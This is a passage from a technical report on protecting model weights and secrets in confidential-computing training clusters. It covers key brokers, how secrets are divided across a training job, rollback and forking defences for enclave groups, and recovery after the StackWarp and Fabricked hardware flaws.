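A certificate lets a training server recognise the other servers, but the server also needs keys to the dataset, the checkpoints and perhaps the initial weights. Many deployments keep these keys in a key broker, a service that releases secrets only to machines whose attestation satisfies a policy.

Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* describes the usual exchange, in which the broker is the relying party. A machine requests a secret and answers the broker's nonce with evidence bound to a temporary public key. If the verifier's result satisfies the broker's policy, the broker encrypts the secret to that public key and sends it.

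### A request to Trustee

Trustee is the broker of Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside protected virtual machines. Trustee consists of three services, according to Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee*. The Key Broker Service communicates with the machines, the Attestation Service checks evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service supplies the expected measurements.

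To get the key to a checkpoint, a server in the training job would make the three calls named in Ortiz's slides on the protocol: `/auth`, `/attest` and `/resource`.

1. An agent inside the server's virtual machine calls `/auth`. The broker replies with a nonce and a cookie that identifies the session.
2. The agent collects evidence from the eight GPUs and then requests the CPU's report. It includes a hash of the GPU evidence in that report, so that nobody can remove or swap a GPU's evidence in transit.
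3. The agent sends all the evidence with `/attest`, and the broker passes it to the Attestation Service. A verifier module for each type of hardware checks the signatures and extracts the claims, such as measurements and firmware versions.
4. The Attestation Service compares these claims with the reference values, following its attestation policy. It grades each device, with "affirming" as the best grade, and returns the grades in a signed token.
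5. The agent calls `/resource` with the token and the path of the secret. The broker applies a separate resource policy to the path and the token. If the policy allows the release, the broker fetches the secret and sends it encrypted.

The attestation policy depends on how the virtual machine boots, and most users of Confidential Containers can keep the default. The resource policy depends on which nodes should get each secret. One example in the documentation releases secrets under one path only to AMD machines and secrets under another only to Intel machines.

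Trustee's default resource policy is too weak for a training job. It denies requests without valid TEE evidence, as NVIDIA's *Attestation* says, but it accepts evidence from any real TEE, whatever its firmware or code. An attacker can satisfy it by renting a genuine TEE and running their own program in it. The cloud provider kvant similarly argues in *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) that a valid report and certificate chain show that the hardware is genuine, not that the workload is trustworthy.

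Even an "affirming" grade may not identify the training program. In Confidential Containers, the measurement covers the guest operating system and its agents but not the container images. According to Red Hat, measuring the images too would slow startup, because several gigabytes would have to be hashed, and would require a separate virtual machine image for each application. Workload owners encrypt or sign the container images instead. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) argues that, with this approach, a verifier can confirm that a trusted kernel is running but not that a particular workload is.

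The objection applies when the broker checks only the measurement. Owners can also use the launch-time field in the attestation report to fix further configuration, including a policy that limits what the host may ask the guest to do. If that configuration specifies the permitted images and the resource policy requires its hash, the broker releases the checkpoint key only to the training program. Without this check, the key could go to another container in an approved guest.

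Whoever controls the reference values controls which machines pass attestation. Trustee generally takes these values from signed messages, but it also has a testing component, on by default, that accepts unsigned ones. A command-line tool can send such messages to the Reference Value Provider Service without the broker's administrator key. If that service is reachable from outside, an outsider could add a measurement to the approved list.

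### Evidence from GPUs

As of 2026, NVIDIA's documentation requires evidence from both the CPU and the GPU before Trustee releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model. The GPU evidence covers the GPU's firmware and driver. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verification result includes their versions, whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, and whether the nonce is correct. The CPU evidence still has to identify the training program.

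Trustee grades each device separately, so a server with eight GPUs has nine grades. The sample policies in the Confidential Containers documentation check only the first CPU's grade. Under these policies, the broker would release a checkpoint key to a server that presented no GPU evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires both the CPU and the GPU to pass.

The GPU check can also make the broker depend on NVIDIA. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, the company's version of Trustee uses an NVIDIA-operated cloud service that holds the reference values for GPU firmware. Intel describes a similar arrangement, in which Intel's service checks the CPU and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. If all the servers in the running example had to attest again after a restart, NVIDIA's service would have to check 16,384 GPUs. If that service were unreachable, the whole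 job would wait.

*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, an IETF draft (Kostal, 2026), defines a single attestation result for an Intel virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. The key broker would then need to check only one signed statement, but would have to trust whoever combined the results.

### Key release in the large clouds

Cloud providers build the same pattern into their key stores. In Azure, a key's owner attaches a release policy when creating the key. According to Microsoft, a virtual machine gets a signed token from Microsoft's attestation service and presents it to the key store with proof of its Azure identity. If the token satisfies the policy, the key store encrypts the key to a public key contained in the token.

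The policy in Microsoft's worked example requires only an AMD SEV-SNP machine that complies with Azure's standards. It doesn't name any software, so account permissions determine which machine gets the key. For a training key, the owner would have to add the expected measurements to the policy. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says policies can so far test only whether two values are equal, so an owner can't require "this firmware version or newer" and has to list each acceptable version.

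Azure's attestation tokens are valid for eight hours, so a machine could present a token issued before someone discovered a flaw in its firmware. The key's owner can change the release policy unless they mark it as immutable, according to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*. An immutable policy protects the key from an administrator who later turns hostile, but if the policy names the measurement of the training image, each update to that image needs a new key.

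Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers may choose another verifier. According to the grammar, any attestation server may work if its tokens meet certain requirements, but Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* allows only claims from Microsoft's own service.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attaches conditions to keys in its Key Management Service (KMS). A condition can require a specific image hash for a Nitro enclave or, since AWS (2025) introduced attestation for ordinary virtual machines, specific boot measurements for those machines. Nitro enclaves have no network connection of their own, so requests pass through the virtual machine that started the enclave. KMS encrypts its response to the public key in the enclave's attestation document, so the virtual machine can't read it.

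The default policy on an AWS key gives the owning account full access, including decryption without an enclave. AWS recommends narrower permissions and suggests leaving out the account's right to decrypt. An administrator who can still edit the policy could restore that right or remove the condition on the image.

Google Confidential Space is for organisations that want to combine data without showing it to one another. Each organisation encrypts its data under a key it controls and sets the condition for using that key, such as requiring the container image to match an approved hash. A separate party starts the machine, and Google's attestation service checks it. An administrator at one organisation can loosen the rules only for that organisation's data, which would suit a training dataset with several owners.

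### Coordinators with a manifest

Edgeless Systems' MarbleRun and Contrast combine the broker with the certificate issuer. The owner writes a manifest file listing the permitted workloads and their expected measurements, and gives it to a coordinator that runs in an enclave. When a workload starts, the coordinator attests it, then sends it a certificate and the secrets that the manifest assigns to it. An outsider only has to attest the coordinator and check the manifest. MarbleRun works with Intel SGX enclaves, and Contrast with confidential containers on Kubernetes.

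A Contrast manifest names the keys that can authorise changes to it, so a cluster administrator without one of those keys can't add a workload. When someone changes the manifest, the coordinator starts issuing certificates from a new authority. Workloads can then choose to trust only peers that the coordinator admitted under the current manifest, much as training servers could require the current membership epoch.

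| Service | Who writes the policy | Who checks the evidence | Who could override the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Holder of the administrator key | Trustee, in some versions with NVIDIA | That holder, or whoever controls the broker's host |
| Azure | Owner of the key | Microsoft | Anyone who may change the key, unless the policy is immutable |
| AWS KMS | Account that owns the key | Amazon | Administrators of that account |
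| Google Confidential Space | Each data owner | Google | Each data owner, for its own key |
| MarbleRun, Contrast | Author of the manifest | The coordinator's enclave | Holders of the update keys in the manifest |

In the three cloud services, the provider usually runs the machine, checks its evidence and stores the key, so attestation protects much better against individual insiders than against the provider as a company. The same is true of Azure Confidential Ledger. A model owner who distrusts the provider would have to run the broker elsewhere.

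### Access without a member list

A key broker's policy determines which machines can receive a secret, so the broker doesn't need a list of members. A group such as a Confidential Consortium Framework service does keep such a list, and each member can identify the others. Two machines that get the same key from a broker may have no record of each other. Adding a machine doesn't change any quorum, so a broker can serve two servers or 2,048 under the same rules.

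The policy, however, describes a type of machine, not a fixed set. If the operator starts 3,000 servers with the approved image, all of them can get the key. Trustee's resource policy takes only the path and the token as inputs, and neither shows how many machines already have the secret. The broker can log its releases, and AWS includes the enclave's image hash in its logs, but somebody has to read the log and decide whether a machine is surplus.

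A broker also can't take back a secret it has released. If the owner tightens the policy, the broker refuses later requests, but earlier recipients keep the key, as an expelled node does. The owner can tell approved code to delete the key, but the operator can block that command by cutting off the network. An expiry date in the key store has no effect on a copy inside an enclave.

Some key stores limit what a machine can read after it loses access by never releasing the master key. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) explains that AWS's master keys never leave KMS, which performs operations with them. The enclave receives only data keys, each of which encrypts part of the data. If a policy change revokes the enclave's access, it can still read data whose keys it already has, but it can't decrypt any more data keys. Azure's secure release exports the key itself, so a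 machine that received it can read everything encrypted under that key, including data that others add later.

### Dividing the secrets of a training job

Suppose each copy of the model in the running example is spread over 16 servers, so the 2,048 servers form 128 groups. The servers need different secrets at different times. A single key for the whole job would be simplest, but any compromised server could then expose everything.

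| Secret | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, if the job starts from an existing model | Each server, for its part of the model | Once, at the start |
| Dataset | Each group, for its share of the text | Throughout the run |
| Checkpoint, for saving | One group's 16 servers | Every ten minutes |
| Checkpoint, for loading | Each server, for its part of the model | After a restart |

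If each group's share of the data has its own key, a compromised server could expose less than 1% of the dataset in a single pass, instead of all of it. A spare server that takes over needs only the key for its new group.

The owner can stop releasing the initial-weights key as soon as the job has saved its first few checkpoints, because later restarts load those instead. The key then exists only in the broker and in any server that failed to delete it. This has almost no downside and prevents machines that join later from decrypting the initial weights.

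Saving a checkpoint requires no secret from the broker. Each server can generate a new key, encrypt its part of the model with it, encrypt that key with the broker's public key, and then delete the unencrypted key. To load the checkpoint, a server sends the encrypted key to the broker, which checks the server before decrypting the key. At 144 checkpoints a day and 16 parts each, the job would create 2,304 keys a day, and the broker would not have to store any of them.

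Short-lived keys mainly protect later checkpoints. An attacker who reads a server's memory gets that server's part of the current weights regardless of which keys the server holds, and older checkpoints are usually worth less. But if the job used one checkpoint key throughout, the attacker could also decrypt the final model months after the server had left the job. With a new key for each checkpoint, the attacker would have to get past the broker again.

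Dividing the model's keys by position, so that each server can decrypt only one part of the checkpoint, may not stop a compromised server from seeing the entire model. In sharded data parallelism, a common way to save GPU memory, each GPU collects the weights of one layer after another during a step.

The other weakness is that the operator chooses which position a server claims when it starts. Someone who has broken one server's TEE could restart it 16 times, claim a different position each time, and collect all 16 parts. To prevent this, the broker has to keep a member list that assigns each position to one server's public key for the current membership epoch, which it otherwise doesn't need.

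### When the broker fails

A broker outage doesn't affect a running job until a server needs a key. With the arrangement above, the job can continue to save checkpoints. But a restart before the broker recovers would leave all 16,384 GPUs idle, wasting about 273 GPU-hours per minute. NVIDIA leaves high availability for Trustee to the operator.

An owner can run several copies of the broker, but the copies must agree on the policy. If the owner removes a measurement from the policy and one copy misses the change, that copy can still release keys to a server running the old code. The owner could keep the policy in a replicated ledger, such as a Confidential Consortium Framework service, so that every copy reads the same version.

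Losing the broker's stored keys would be worse than an outage, because nobody could read the checkpoints again. An external key store reduces this risk. Customers activate Azure's most protected one, Managed HSM, with three to ten key pairs and choose how many are needed to restore its contents, according to Cloudaware's *Azure Key Vault Managed HSM is not used whenever required*. This prevents a single person from restoring a backup elsewhere, but does not by itself require several people to approve a change to a key's release policy.

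### When its administrator is hostile

The holder of Trustee's administrator key can replace the resource policy with one that allows every request. By default, Trustee also keeps secrets as files on its host. Storing them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keys, protects the stored copies, but the broker still reads them in plaintext, so an attacker who controls the broker can too. Confidential Containers therefore advises users to run Trustee in a trusted environment, such as a local server, a trusted third party's machine or another enclave. If Trustee runs on Kubernetes under the project's management software, the whole cluster has to be trusted, because the policies are ordinary configuration entries in the cluster, as Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* shows.

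Running the broker in an enclave, as MarbleRun and Contrast do with their coordinators, protects it from the host's administrator. The enclave doesn't protect the secrets from people authorised to change the policy, so if a job has several owners, they would want more than one of them to approve each change.

The owners can also split each key among brokers run by different parties. A server then collects enough shares to rebuild the key inside its enclave, as a Confidential Consortium Framework service does with recovery shares. With three brokers and a threshold of two, the job tolerates one broker outage, and one hostile administrator learns nothing about the key. If the threshold is three, even two hostile administrators learn nothing, but one broker outage blocks every restart.

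This protection depends on each party writing its own policy. If all three copy the same list of measurements from one supplier, a bad entry on that list can lead them all to release their shares. Splitting the key also doesn't help if the flaw is in the training servers, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key could deceive each broker in turn and rebuild the split key outside any enclave.

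## Rollback and forking attacks on groups of enclaves

Suppose a model's owner finds a flaw in the training code and removes that version from the key broker's policy. If the broker runs in an enclave that saves its policy to disk, the operator can undo the change with a rollback attack, which doesn't require breaking any encryption. The operator stops the broker and restarts it with a copy of the disk from before the change. The broker decrypts the old policy, which still allows the flawed version, and releases keys to servers that run it. In a forking attack, the operator runs two copies of the broker, delivers the owner's update to only one, and directs the servers with the flawed code to the other.

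### Old files and second copies

A simpler enclave shows how both attacks work. Suppose it may pay out 100 dollars in total and seals the remaining amount to disk after each payment. It receives a request for 80 dollars and then one for 60. If the operator is honest, the enclave pays the 80, seals the remaining 20 and refuses the 60.

A dishonest operator can stop the enclave after the first payment and restart it with the older file, which still shows a balance of 100. The enclave then pays the 60 as well, for a total of 140 dollars. The older file decrypts successfully because the enclave did write it, and sealing doesn't prove that a file is the latest version.

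The operator can also start a second copy of the program on the same machine and give both copies the file that shows 100. They send the request for 80 to one copy and the request for 60 to the other, and both pay. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Forking Way* that SGX doesn't prevent this, because both copies get the same sealing key.

Allowing only one running copy of an enclave per machine would not prevent forking, because the operator could keep two saved states and switch between them, loading one for some users and the other for the rest. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) note in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that users cannot detect such a split unless they communicate directly with one another.

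Some forking attacks don't need old state, so protecting the saved files doesn't stop them. For example, if an enclave draws lottery numbers, an operator can run ten copies and publish the draw they like best.

### Raft nodes that return with an old disk

Replication alone doesn't protect an ordinary Raft group from rollback, because a restarting node doesn't check its saved state against the other nodes' copies. Each node saves its current view, its vote in that view and its log to its own disk, and continues from there after a crash. This is safe if disks return the latest data, but a hostile operator can supply older data instead.

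In *Engraft*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) listed 17 ways an operator could tamper with a Raft node's files or messages. They ran a model checker on each, for groups of three and five nodes, and stopped each search after 20 billion states. For eight of the 17, the model checker found a sequence of steps that broke Raft's guarantees. The other nine are not proven harmless, because the searches were incomplete.

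Encrypting the files prevents two of the eight attacks, and encrypting and authenticating the messages prevents three more. The remaining three use old files that a node actually wrote, containing a view number, a vote or a log.

Rolling back a node that has already voted can give a group two leaders. Suppose A and E both stand for election in a group of five, and A wins with votes from A, B and C. The operator then restarts C with a copy of its disk from before the election. C has no record of its vote, so it votes for E, which now has a majority with C, D and E. The group has two leaders in the same view, which the election bug in the Confidential Consortium Framework could also have caused.

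Restoring an old log on a single node can erase a committed entry. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the leader A copies an entry to B and C, and the entry commits because three of the five nodes hold it. The operator then restarts A with a log from before the entry. A, D and E now have equally old logs, so they can elect E without B or C. E writes a different entry at the same position, and B and C overwrite the committed entry with it. Signal's larger quorums prevent this, because three votes out of five would not elect a leader.

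Wang and colleagues name Signal's service and the framework among the systems that rely on Raft inside enclaves to withstand hostile hosts. But these attacks work only if a node resumes from its own disk. Signal's nodes keep their data only in memory, and a framework node that restarts doesn't resume its old identity.

Wang and colleagues also found that an operator who controls two of five nodes can keep the other three from ever leading. Suppose the operator controls A, the current leader, and B. A stops sending its regular messages to B, C and D, which then try to start an election. The operator blocks requests for B's vote, so only B collects a majority. B then returns the lead to A the same way. Whichever of the two leads can ignore users' requests. In Engraft, a user whose request goes unanswered sends it to every node, and the followers start an election if the leader still doesn't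 respond.

### Counters in hardware and on other machines

One defence against old files is a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can only go up. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves its state and writes the new value into the file. After a restart, it rejects any file whose value doesn't match the counter.

The enclave cannot save the file and raise the counter in a single step, so a crash can happen between the two. If it raises the counter first and then crashes, the newest file no longer matches the counter and the enclave cannot resume. If it saves the file first, an attacker can collect several files with the same counter value and choose among them.

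Hardware counters are also slow. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites about 97 milliseconds to raise a counter in a TPM, a security chip found in many servers, and 35 milliseconds to read it. If each save raises the counter, an enclave could save its state only about ten times a second. Intel once offered counters for SGX, but Wang and colleagues report that it has removed them from its development kit and that recent server processors lack the chip the counters used. A hardware counter also belongs to one machine, so an enclave cannot move to another without help from a trusted party.

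Other enclaves can keep the counter instead, as in ROTE (2017). Wang and colleagues adapted part of ROTE's protocol for Engraft, in which each of the 2*f* + 1 nodes keeps a small table in enclave memory. The table holds every node's view, vote and log hash, while the logs stay encrypted on disk.

1. A node that changes its view, vote or log sends the new table entry to the others and waits for *f* replies.
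2. It then asks those nodes to confirm that they still hold the entry. It needs *f* confirmations before it can continue.
3. After a restart, it collects the tables of *f* + 1 nodes and takes the newest version of each entry. If the log on its disk doesn't match the hash, the disk is old.

If more than *f* nodes restart at once, too few tables survive and the group cannot recover by itself. A power cut to the whole group would cause this, so the nodes need to be in different places.

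Wang and colleagues measured how much rollback protection slowed Engraft in a group of five nodes spread over three data centres. Engraft handled about 17,400 requests per second, 42% fewer than the 30,200 it handled when they replaced the shared table with a simulated counter that had no overhead. The protection also raised the average delay from 42 to 106 milliseconds. Without enclaves or encryption, the same software handled 76,800 requests per second, so running Raft inside SGX reduced throughput even more than the rollback protection did.

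The overhead grows with the group because the number of messages rises with the square of the number of nodes. In one data centre, Engraft's throughput fell from 33,000 requests per second with three nodes to 5,300 with 31, while the unprotected software's fell from 218,000 to 91,000. Engraft also has no way to change its members. Wang and colleagues warn that if the Raft group and the table's group changed at different times, a node might store its state with machines that were no longer members.

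Narrator also uses a group of enclaves to protect the state of other programs, and it is safe only if nobody forks the group itself. To expose a second Narrator enclave on the same machine, each enclave writes an identifier tied to its machine to a blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep and extend together. Wilde and colleagues point out that some blockchains, including Bitcoin's, can split temporarily. During a split, an operator could register one enclave on each branch.

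### Records kept by a ledger or by users

An enclave can also record each new state, or a hash of it, in an external ledger and check the ledger after a restart. Nimble uses an attested ledger, and many blockchain systems use the blockchain itself. The ledger's speed limits how often the enclave can save its state. Wilde and colleagues give average intervals of 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks and ten minutes between Bitcoin blocks.

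The operator controls the enclave's network connection and may show it an old copy of the ledger. The enclave therefore has to reach at least one honest ledger node, or include the latest ledger position it has seen in every answer so that users can compare it with the ledger. The ledger's own nodes also need protection against rollback, which this method cannot provide.

Lightweight Collective Memory, a protocol by Brandenburger and colleagues, relies on its users to help detect rollback and forking. The enclave numbers every operation and extends a hash over the entire history. Each user keeps the number and hash from their last operation and sends both with the next request. If the operator has restored an old state or moved the user to another copy of the enclave, these values don't match the enclave's, and the enclave stops.

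An operator can still fork the service by keeping each user with the same copy permanently. To expose this, the enclave reports to users the number of the latest operation that a majority of them have seen. For users on a branch with less than a majority, that number stops rising.

The protocol needs one server and no special counter. In tests, a simple data store running in SGX with the protocol reached 72 to 98% of its throughput without it. But all users must trust one another, because they share one communication key, and an administrator has to replace that key when a user leaves. The protocol only detects attacks, so someone has to find the latest state after the enclave stops.

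### Recovery from peers

A restarted node could ignore its disk and ask the other nodes for the current state. However, *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that taking the newest state that a majority reports is not safe.

Suppose a user stores a value on nodes A, B and C and waits for two confirmations. B confirms, then restarts and loses its memory. B asks A and C for their state, but the value hasn't reached either of them yet, so B rejoins without it. A then receives the value and confirms. The user has two confirmations, but only A holds the value, so the value is lost if A fails. Engraft's second round of messages catches this case, because B can no longer confirm the value.

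Keshavarzi and colleagues found safety bugs in some earlier recovery protocols and designed their own, TEE-REX, for groups that store values users can read and overwrite. It needs no disk or counter, but requires at least *d* + *c* + 1 nodes, where *d* is the number that stay down or never stop crashing, and *c* is the number that crash at least once. With *d* = 1 and *c* = 2, the group needs four nodes. A read or write takes two round trips when nothing fails, the same as in storage that tolerates only crashes.

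They also calculated how many nodes a group needs when fixed limits on failures apply throughout its life. Let *k* be the number of faulty nodes, *r* the number of those that may return with old data, and *b* the number of healthy nodes that may restart. The group then needs

*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

To tolerate one faulty node, a group needs three nodes if the healthy ones never restart, because *b* is then zero. It needs four if one healthy node may restart and the faulty one may return with old data. Without any known limit on *b* and *r*, the formula gives 3*k* + 1, the same number that protocols without TEEs need to tolerate malicious nodes, so enclaves would not reduce the number of machines.

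A node that loses its state can recover its log from its peers more easily than its votes, because many nodes store the log entries but the other nodes have no reliable record of how that node voted. According to Liu and colleagues, the Achilles protocol solves this by making a restarted node skip several views, so that it cannot vote twice in any of them. The node is unavailable until the group reaches a later view.

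Chimera, the protocol that Liu and colleagues propose, uses a counter to protect votes from rollback. A node raises the counter by one each time its view rises by one, so the two numbers always match. If the saved file is older than the counter, the node takes its view from the counter and doesn't vote in that view. The same rule handles a crash between raising the counter and saving the file. The node then gets any missing log entries from its peers.

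Views change rarely, so the group uses the slow counter only occasionally rather than for every entry. But a node that missed 100 views has to raise its counter 100 times, which would take almost ten seconds with a TPM. Chimera needs 2*f* + 1 nodes. Liu and colleagues built it on Intel TDX and checked a formal model of it. They assume the set of nodes is fixed and exclude cloning attacks, which they consider a separate problem.

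### Returning as a new node

A restarted node in the Confidential Consortium Framework returns with a new identity, so it doesn't have to prove that its old state is current. It can't vote just because it has an old disk, and a second copy of a node must be admitted separately. The exception is disaster recovery, in which the operator chooses the copy of the ledger that the new service starts from.

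This adds no overhead to ordinary writes, which still need only a majority. The extra work comes at each restart, when the members must give their approval and the state must be copied. Liu and colleagues note that a blockchain's state can be hundreds of gigabytes and take hours or days to copy.

*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) automates the approval. Its consensus protocol, Pallas, groups views into sessions. An enclave that restarts generates a new random identifier and sends a request to rejoin, which the group decides on as it does on any other entry. The restarted enclave can vote only from the start of the next session, when Aegis, the part that moves all nodes to the same view, activates the approved requests.

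The delay keeps two copies of a node from voting in the same view. If approval took effect immediately, some nodes might count the new copy's vote while others still counted the old one's. The leader of a view change also cannot make the decision, because several leaders may be active at once and could accept different copies of the same node.

Pallas needs 2(*f* + *u*) + 1 nodes to tolerate *f* hostile hosts and *u* crashed enclaves at the same time. With one of each, it needs five nodes, and a session lasts three views. The group stays consistent however many enclaves crash over time, but it makes progress only if nodes rejoin faster than others fail. In tests on Amazon's cloud, Decouchant and colleagues report up to 41% more throughput and 29% lower latency than existing protocols.

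| System | What must hold | Nodes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engraft | At most *f* nodes are hostile or restarting at once | 2*f* + 1 | 42% less throughput with five nodes |
| Lightweight Collective Memory | Users trust one another and keep a record of their last operation | One server | 2 to 28% less throughput |
| TEE-REX | At most *d* nodes stay down and *c* ever crash | *d* + *c* + 1 | Two round trips per operation |
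| Chimera | Each node has a trusted counter and nobody clones it | 2*f* + 1 | One counter update per view |
| Confidential Consortium Framework | A majority keeps running | 2*f* + 1 | Approval and a copy of the state at each restart |
| Pallas | Nodes rejoin faster than others fail | 2(*f* + *u*) + 1 | A wait until the next session |

### Cloning attacks on deployed systems

Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain systems that use SGX enclaves and found five vulnerable to forking, four through cloning alone and one through both cloning and rollback. They tested attacks on three that were in use or had a public test network, using test installations to avoid affecting real users.

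| System | What the operator duplicates | Result | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | An enclave that runs a user's program | Users read an outdated state | Add the latest block number to every answer |
| Secret Network | A user's program, under a second address | Users read the state of the wrong copy | Include the address in the encrypted part of the request |
| Ten | An enclave that has already enrolled | The operator has more chances to choose the next batch of transactions | Give each enclave a new key at every start and list the valid keys |

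On Phala, an enclave seals the key that decrypts users' requests and stores it on disk, so a clone on the same machine can obtain the key too. The attacker cut the clone off from the blockchain and sent requests to it. The clone answered from its old state, and users could not tell which copy had replied. Phala's enclaves already sent a regular signal with the latest block number, which another type of node checked but the enclave running the program did not.

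The Secret Network encrypts a request with a key that all its enclaves can derive, but it sent the address of the intended program in plaintext. An attacker on the network path could replace it with the address of another program that has the same code. In the test, a counter that stood at 2 appeared to be at 1. The attacker doesn't need an old disk or control of an enclave's host. Encrypting the address doesn't stop rollback, so Wilde and colleagues also suggest a list of the network's current enclaves and their keys.

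Ten chooses who proposes the next batch of transactions by having every enclave draw a random number, and the lowest number wins. Ten charges a fee for each enclave that enrols, but an operator can enrol one and then clone it. In a network of ten enclaves, an operator with one would win 10% of the draws, or about 53% if they ran ten copies of it. Ten's test version didn't yet return the random numbers, so Wilde and colleagues showed that clones could work side by side, but not that they produced the higher win rate.

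They also describe attacks on academic designs such as FastKitten, which runs contracts for Bitcoin users. The users sign the latest state in each round, so the enclave would detect a rollback. But if the contract is a lottery, the operator can give the same signed state to two copies of the enclave and publish the better result.

The framework resisted the cloning attack that Wilde and colleagues considered, in which a hostile leader runs a second enclave that is one view behind. A user who already knows the newer view disconnects from the outdated enclave. A new user has not seen a view to compare with, so protection also depends on the outdated enclave being unable to commit anything without a quorum.

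Generating a new key each time an enclave starts helps only against cloning. An enclave that saves its state to disk can still load old data after a restart.

### What has to be current in a training job

A training job returns to an older state whenever it reloads a checkpoint. Engineers may also choose an earlier checkpoint, for example if the model has stopped improving, and a rule that accepted only the newest one would prevent this. An operator who forces the job onto an old checkpoint wastes GPU time, but the operator could also waste it by unplugging a cable.

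The choice of checkpoint matters more if the parties have agreed to limit the run's total computation. The count of completed steps must then survive a restart, or the operator could train from the same checkpoint repeatedly without using up the limit. The operator could also repeat a stretch of training with different random choices and keep the preferred result, as in the lottery. The servers could record each save and restart in a ledger, so that the owners can see every return to an older state. At one checkpoint every ten minutes, saves would add 144 entries a day.

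The list of who and what the job currently authorises is the record that must never be rolled back. It contains the public key of the server in each position, the approved code, the minimum TCB versions, the current version of each secret and the membership epoch number. If the owners expel a server in epoch 41 and the operator can restore the record from epoch 40, the certificate issuer and the key broker will accept that server again, even though every check works as intended.

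This record is small and changes slowly. The hashes of 2,048 public keys take up 64 kilobytes, and an entry changes only when a server, a key or the code does. Even a job that replaced a server every hour would make only 24 updates a day. At that rate, the 42% loss of throughput in Engraft or the 97 milliseconds for a TPM counter would hardly matter. A small replicated service can therefore hold the record while the encrypted checkpoints stay in ordinary storage.

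A restarted server cannot rely on a copy of the record on its own disk, so it has to send the service a new nonce and get back a signed answer with the current epoch. In a Confidential Consortium Framework service, an ordinary read may not be enough, because a replaced leader can briefly return old data. The server could instead submit its request as a write, which completes only when a majority of nodes has it. If all 2,048 servers did this at once, the five-node service that handled 64,800 writes a second could process the requests in a fraction of a second.

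The session boundaries in Pallas also suit a training job. The service can approve a replacement at any time, but the new server counts as a member only from the next membership epoch, when every server receives the same list. A job that has to restart with a new server list already has such a boundary.

If an operator runs a second copy of the job with the same keys, that copy also holds the weights. In the running example, each full copy of the model is spread over 16 servers, so the operator would need only 16 extra servers, less than 1% of the cluster. The enclaves would protect these weights as well as they protect the originals, but the owners would not know the copy existed, stopping the main job would not stop it, and an attacker would have more machines to try to break. The broker can prevent this by releasing the checkpoint keys only to servers on the current list, provided that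 the operator cannot roll back or fork the list.

An operator might also get a second copy without attacking the list, by cutting one group of 16 servers off from the network so that the job replaces them. The isolated servers still have the weights in memory. If the code requires every group in each step, they stall. But if it lets the remaining groups continue when one drops out, as Salpekar and colleagues propose, the isolated group could treat the other 127 as lost and continue training alone.

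Certificate expiry dates may not stop an isolated group, because an enclave may get the time from its host, as Engraft's enclaves do. The service that holds the record could instead authorise each server's key for a fixed number of steps. At 20 seconds per step, 180 steps would last an hour, after which the isolated group would have to stop. The main job would also stop if it could not reach the service for an hour.

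## Expelling members and changing secrets after a hardware flaw

A protected member list is only useful if the listed machines can keep secrets. If a hardware flaw lets an operator read enclave memory, the group has to patch or expel the affected machines and replace the secrets they held. When the vendor can fix the flaw with an update, engineers call this process TCB recovery. For several attacks published since 2025, Intel and AMD have offered no such update.

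### From disclosure to a new key

StackWarp is a flaw in AMD processors that lets someone with privileged control of a host run code inside the host's protected virtual machines. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed it in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). A group with AMD nodes would respond to such a flaw in the following order.

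1. Researchers report the flaw to the vendor, usually in private.
2. The vendor releases a patch. For StackWarp, AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025.
3. Operators install the update and restart machines, whose attestation reports then show a higher TCB version.
4. The members raise the minimum TCB version in the group's policy, so that unpatched machines can no longer join.
5. Patched machines replace the unpatched nodes, a few at a time if the group has a quorum to protect.
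6. The members vote out any node that still has the old microcode after a deadline.
7. The group replaces its secrets.

If the members raised the minimum before any patched machine was ready, they could not replace a crashed node. If they waited until the end, an operator could keep adding unpatched machines. The vote on stragglers is necessary because, in the Confidential Consortium Framework, a new minimum applies only to joining nodes. Where a certificate issuer or key broker controls access, the new minimum takes full effect only after old certificates and tokens expire.

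The group changes its secrets last because every member receives the new ones. If an unpatched node were still a member, an attacker on its host could read them too.

AMD's microcode was available three to six months before the public learned of StackWarp, so a group that followed AMD's updates closely could have finished in time. But AMD scheduled the firmware for two of its embedded processor lines for April 2026, three months after the disclosure. A group with nodes on those processors had to expel them or accept the risk. Ruiyi Zhang, one of the researchers, advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading for sensitive virtual machines, since the attack depends on it. AMD's attestation reports include a flag for hyperthreading, so a group could make turning it off a condition of membership.

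AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity, but researchers used it to recover a private RSA key from a protected virtual machine. If every node in a group holds the same key, a similar theft from one node exposes the key for the whole group.

### When a patch is not enough

A second flaw, Fabricked, needs no physical access either. It let a malicious cloud host read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says that ETH Zurich researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on the same part of the processor, published in September 2026, that also forges reports. A group that had just finished TCB recovery for Fabricked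 therefore had reason to doubt its AMD nodes again.

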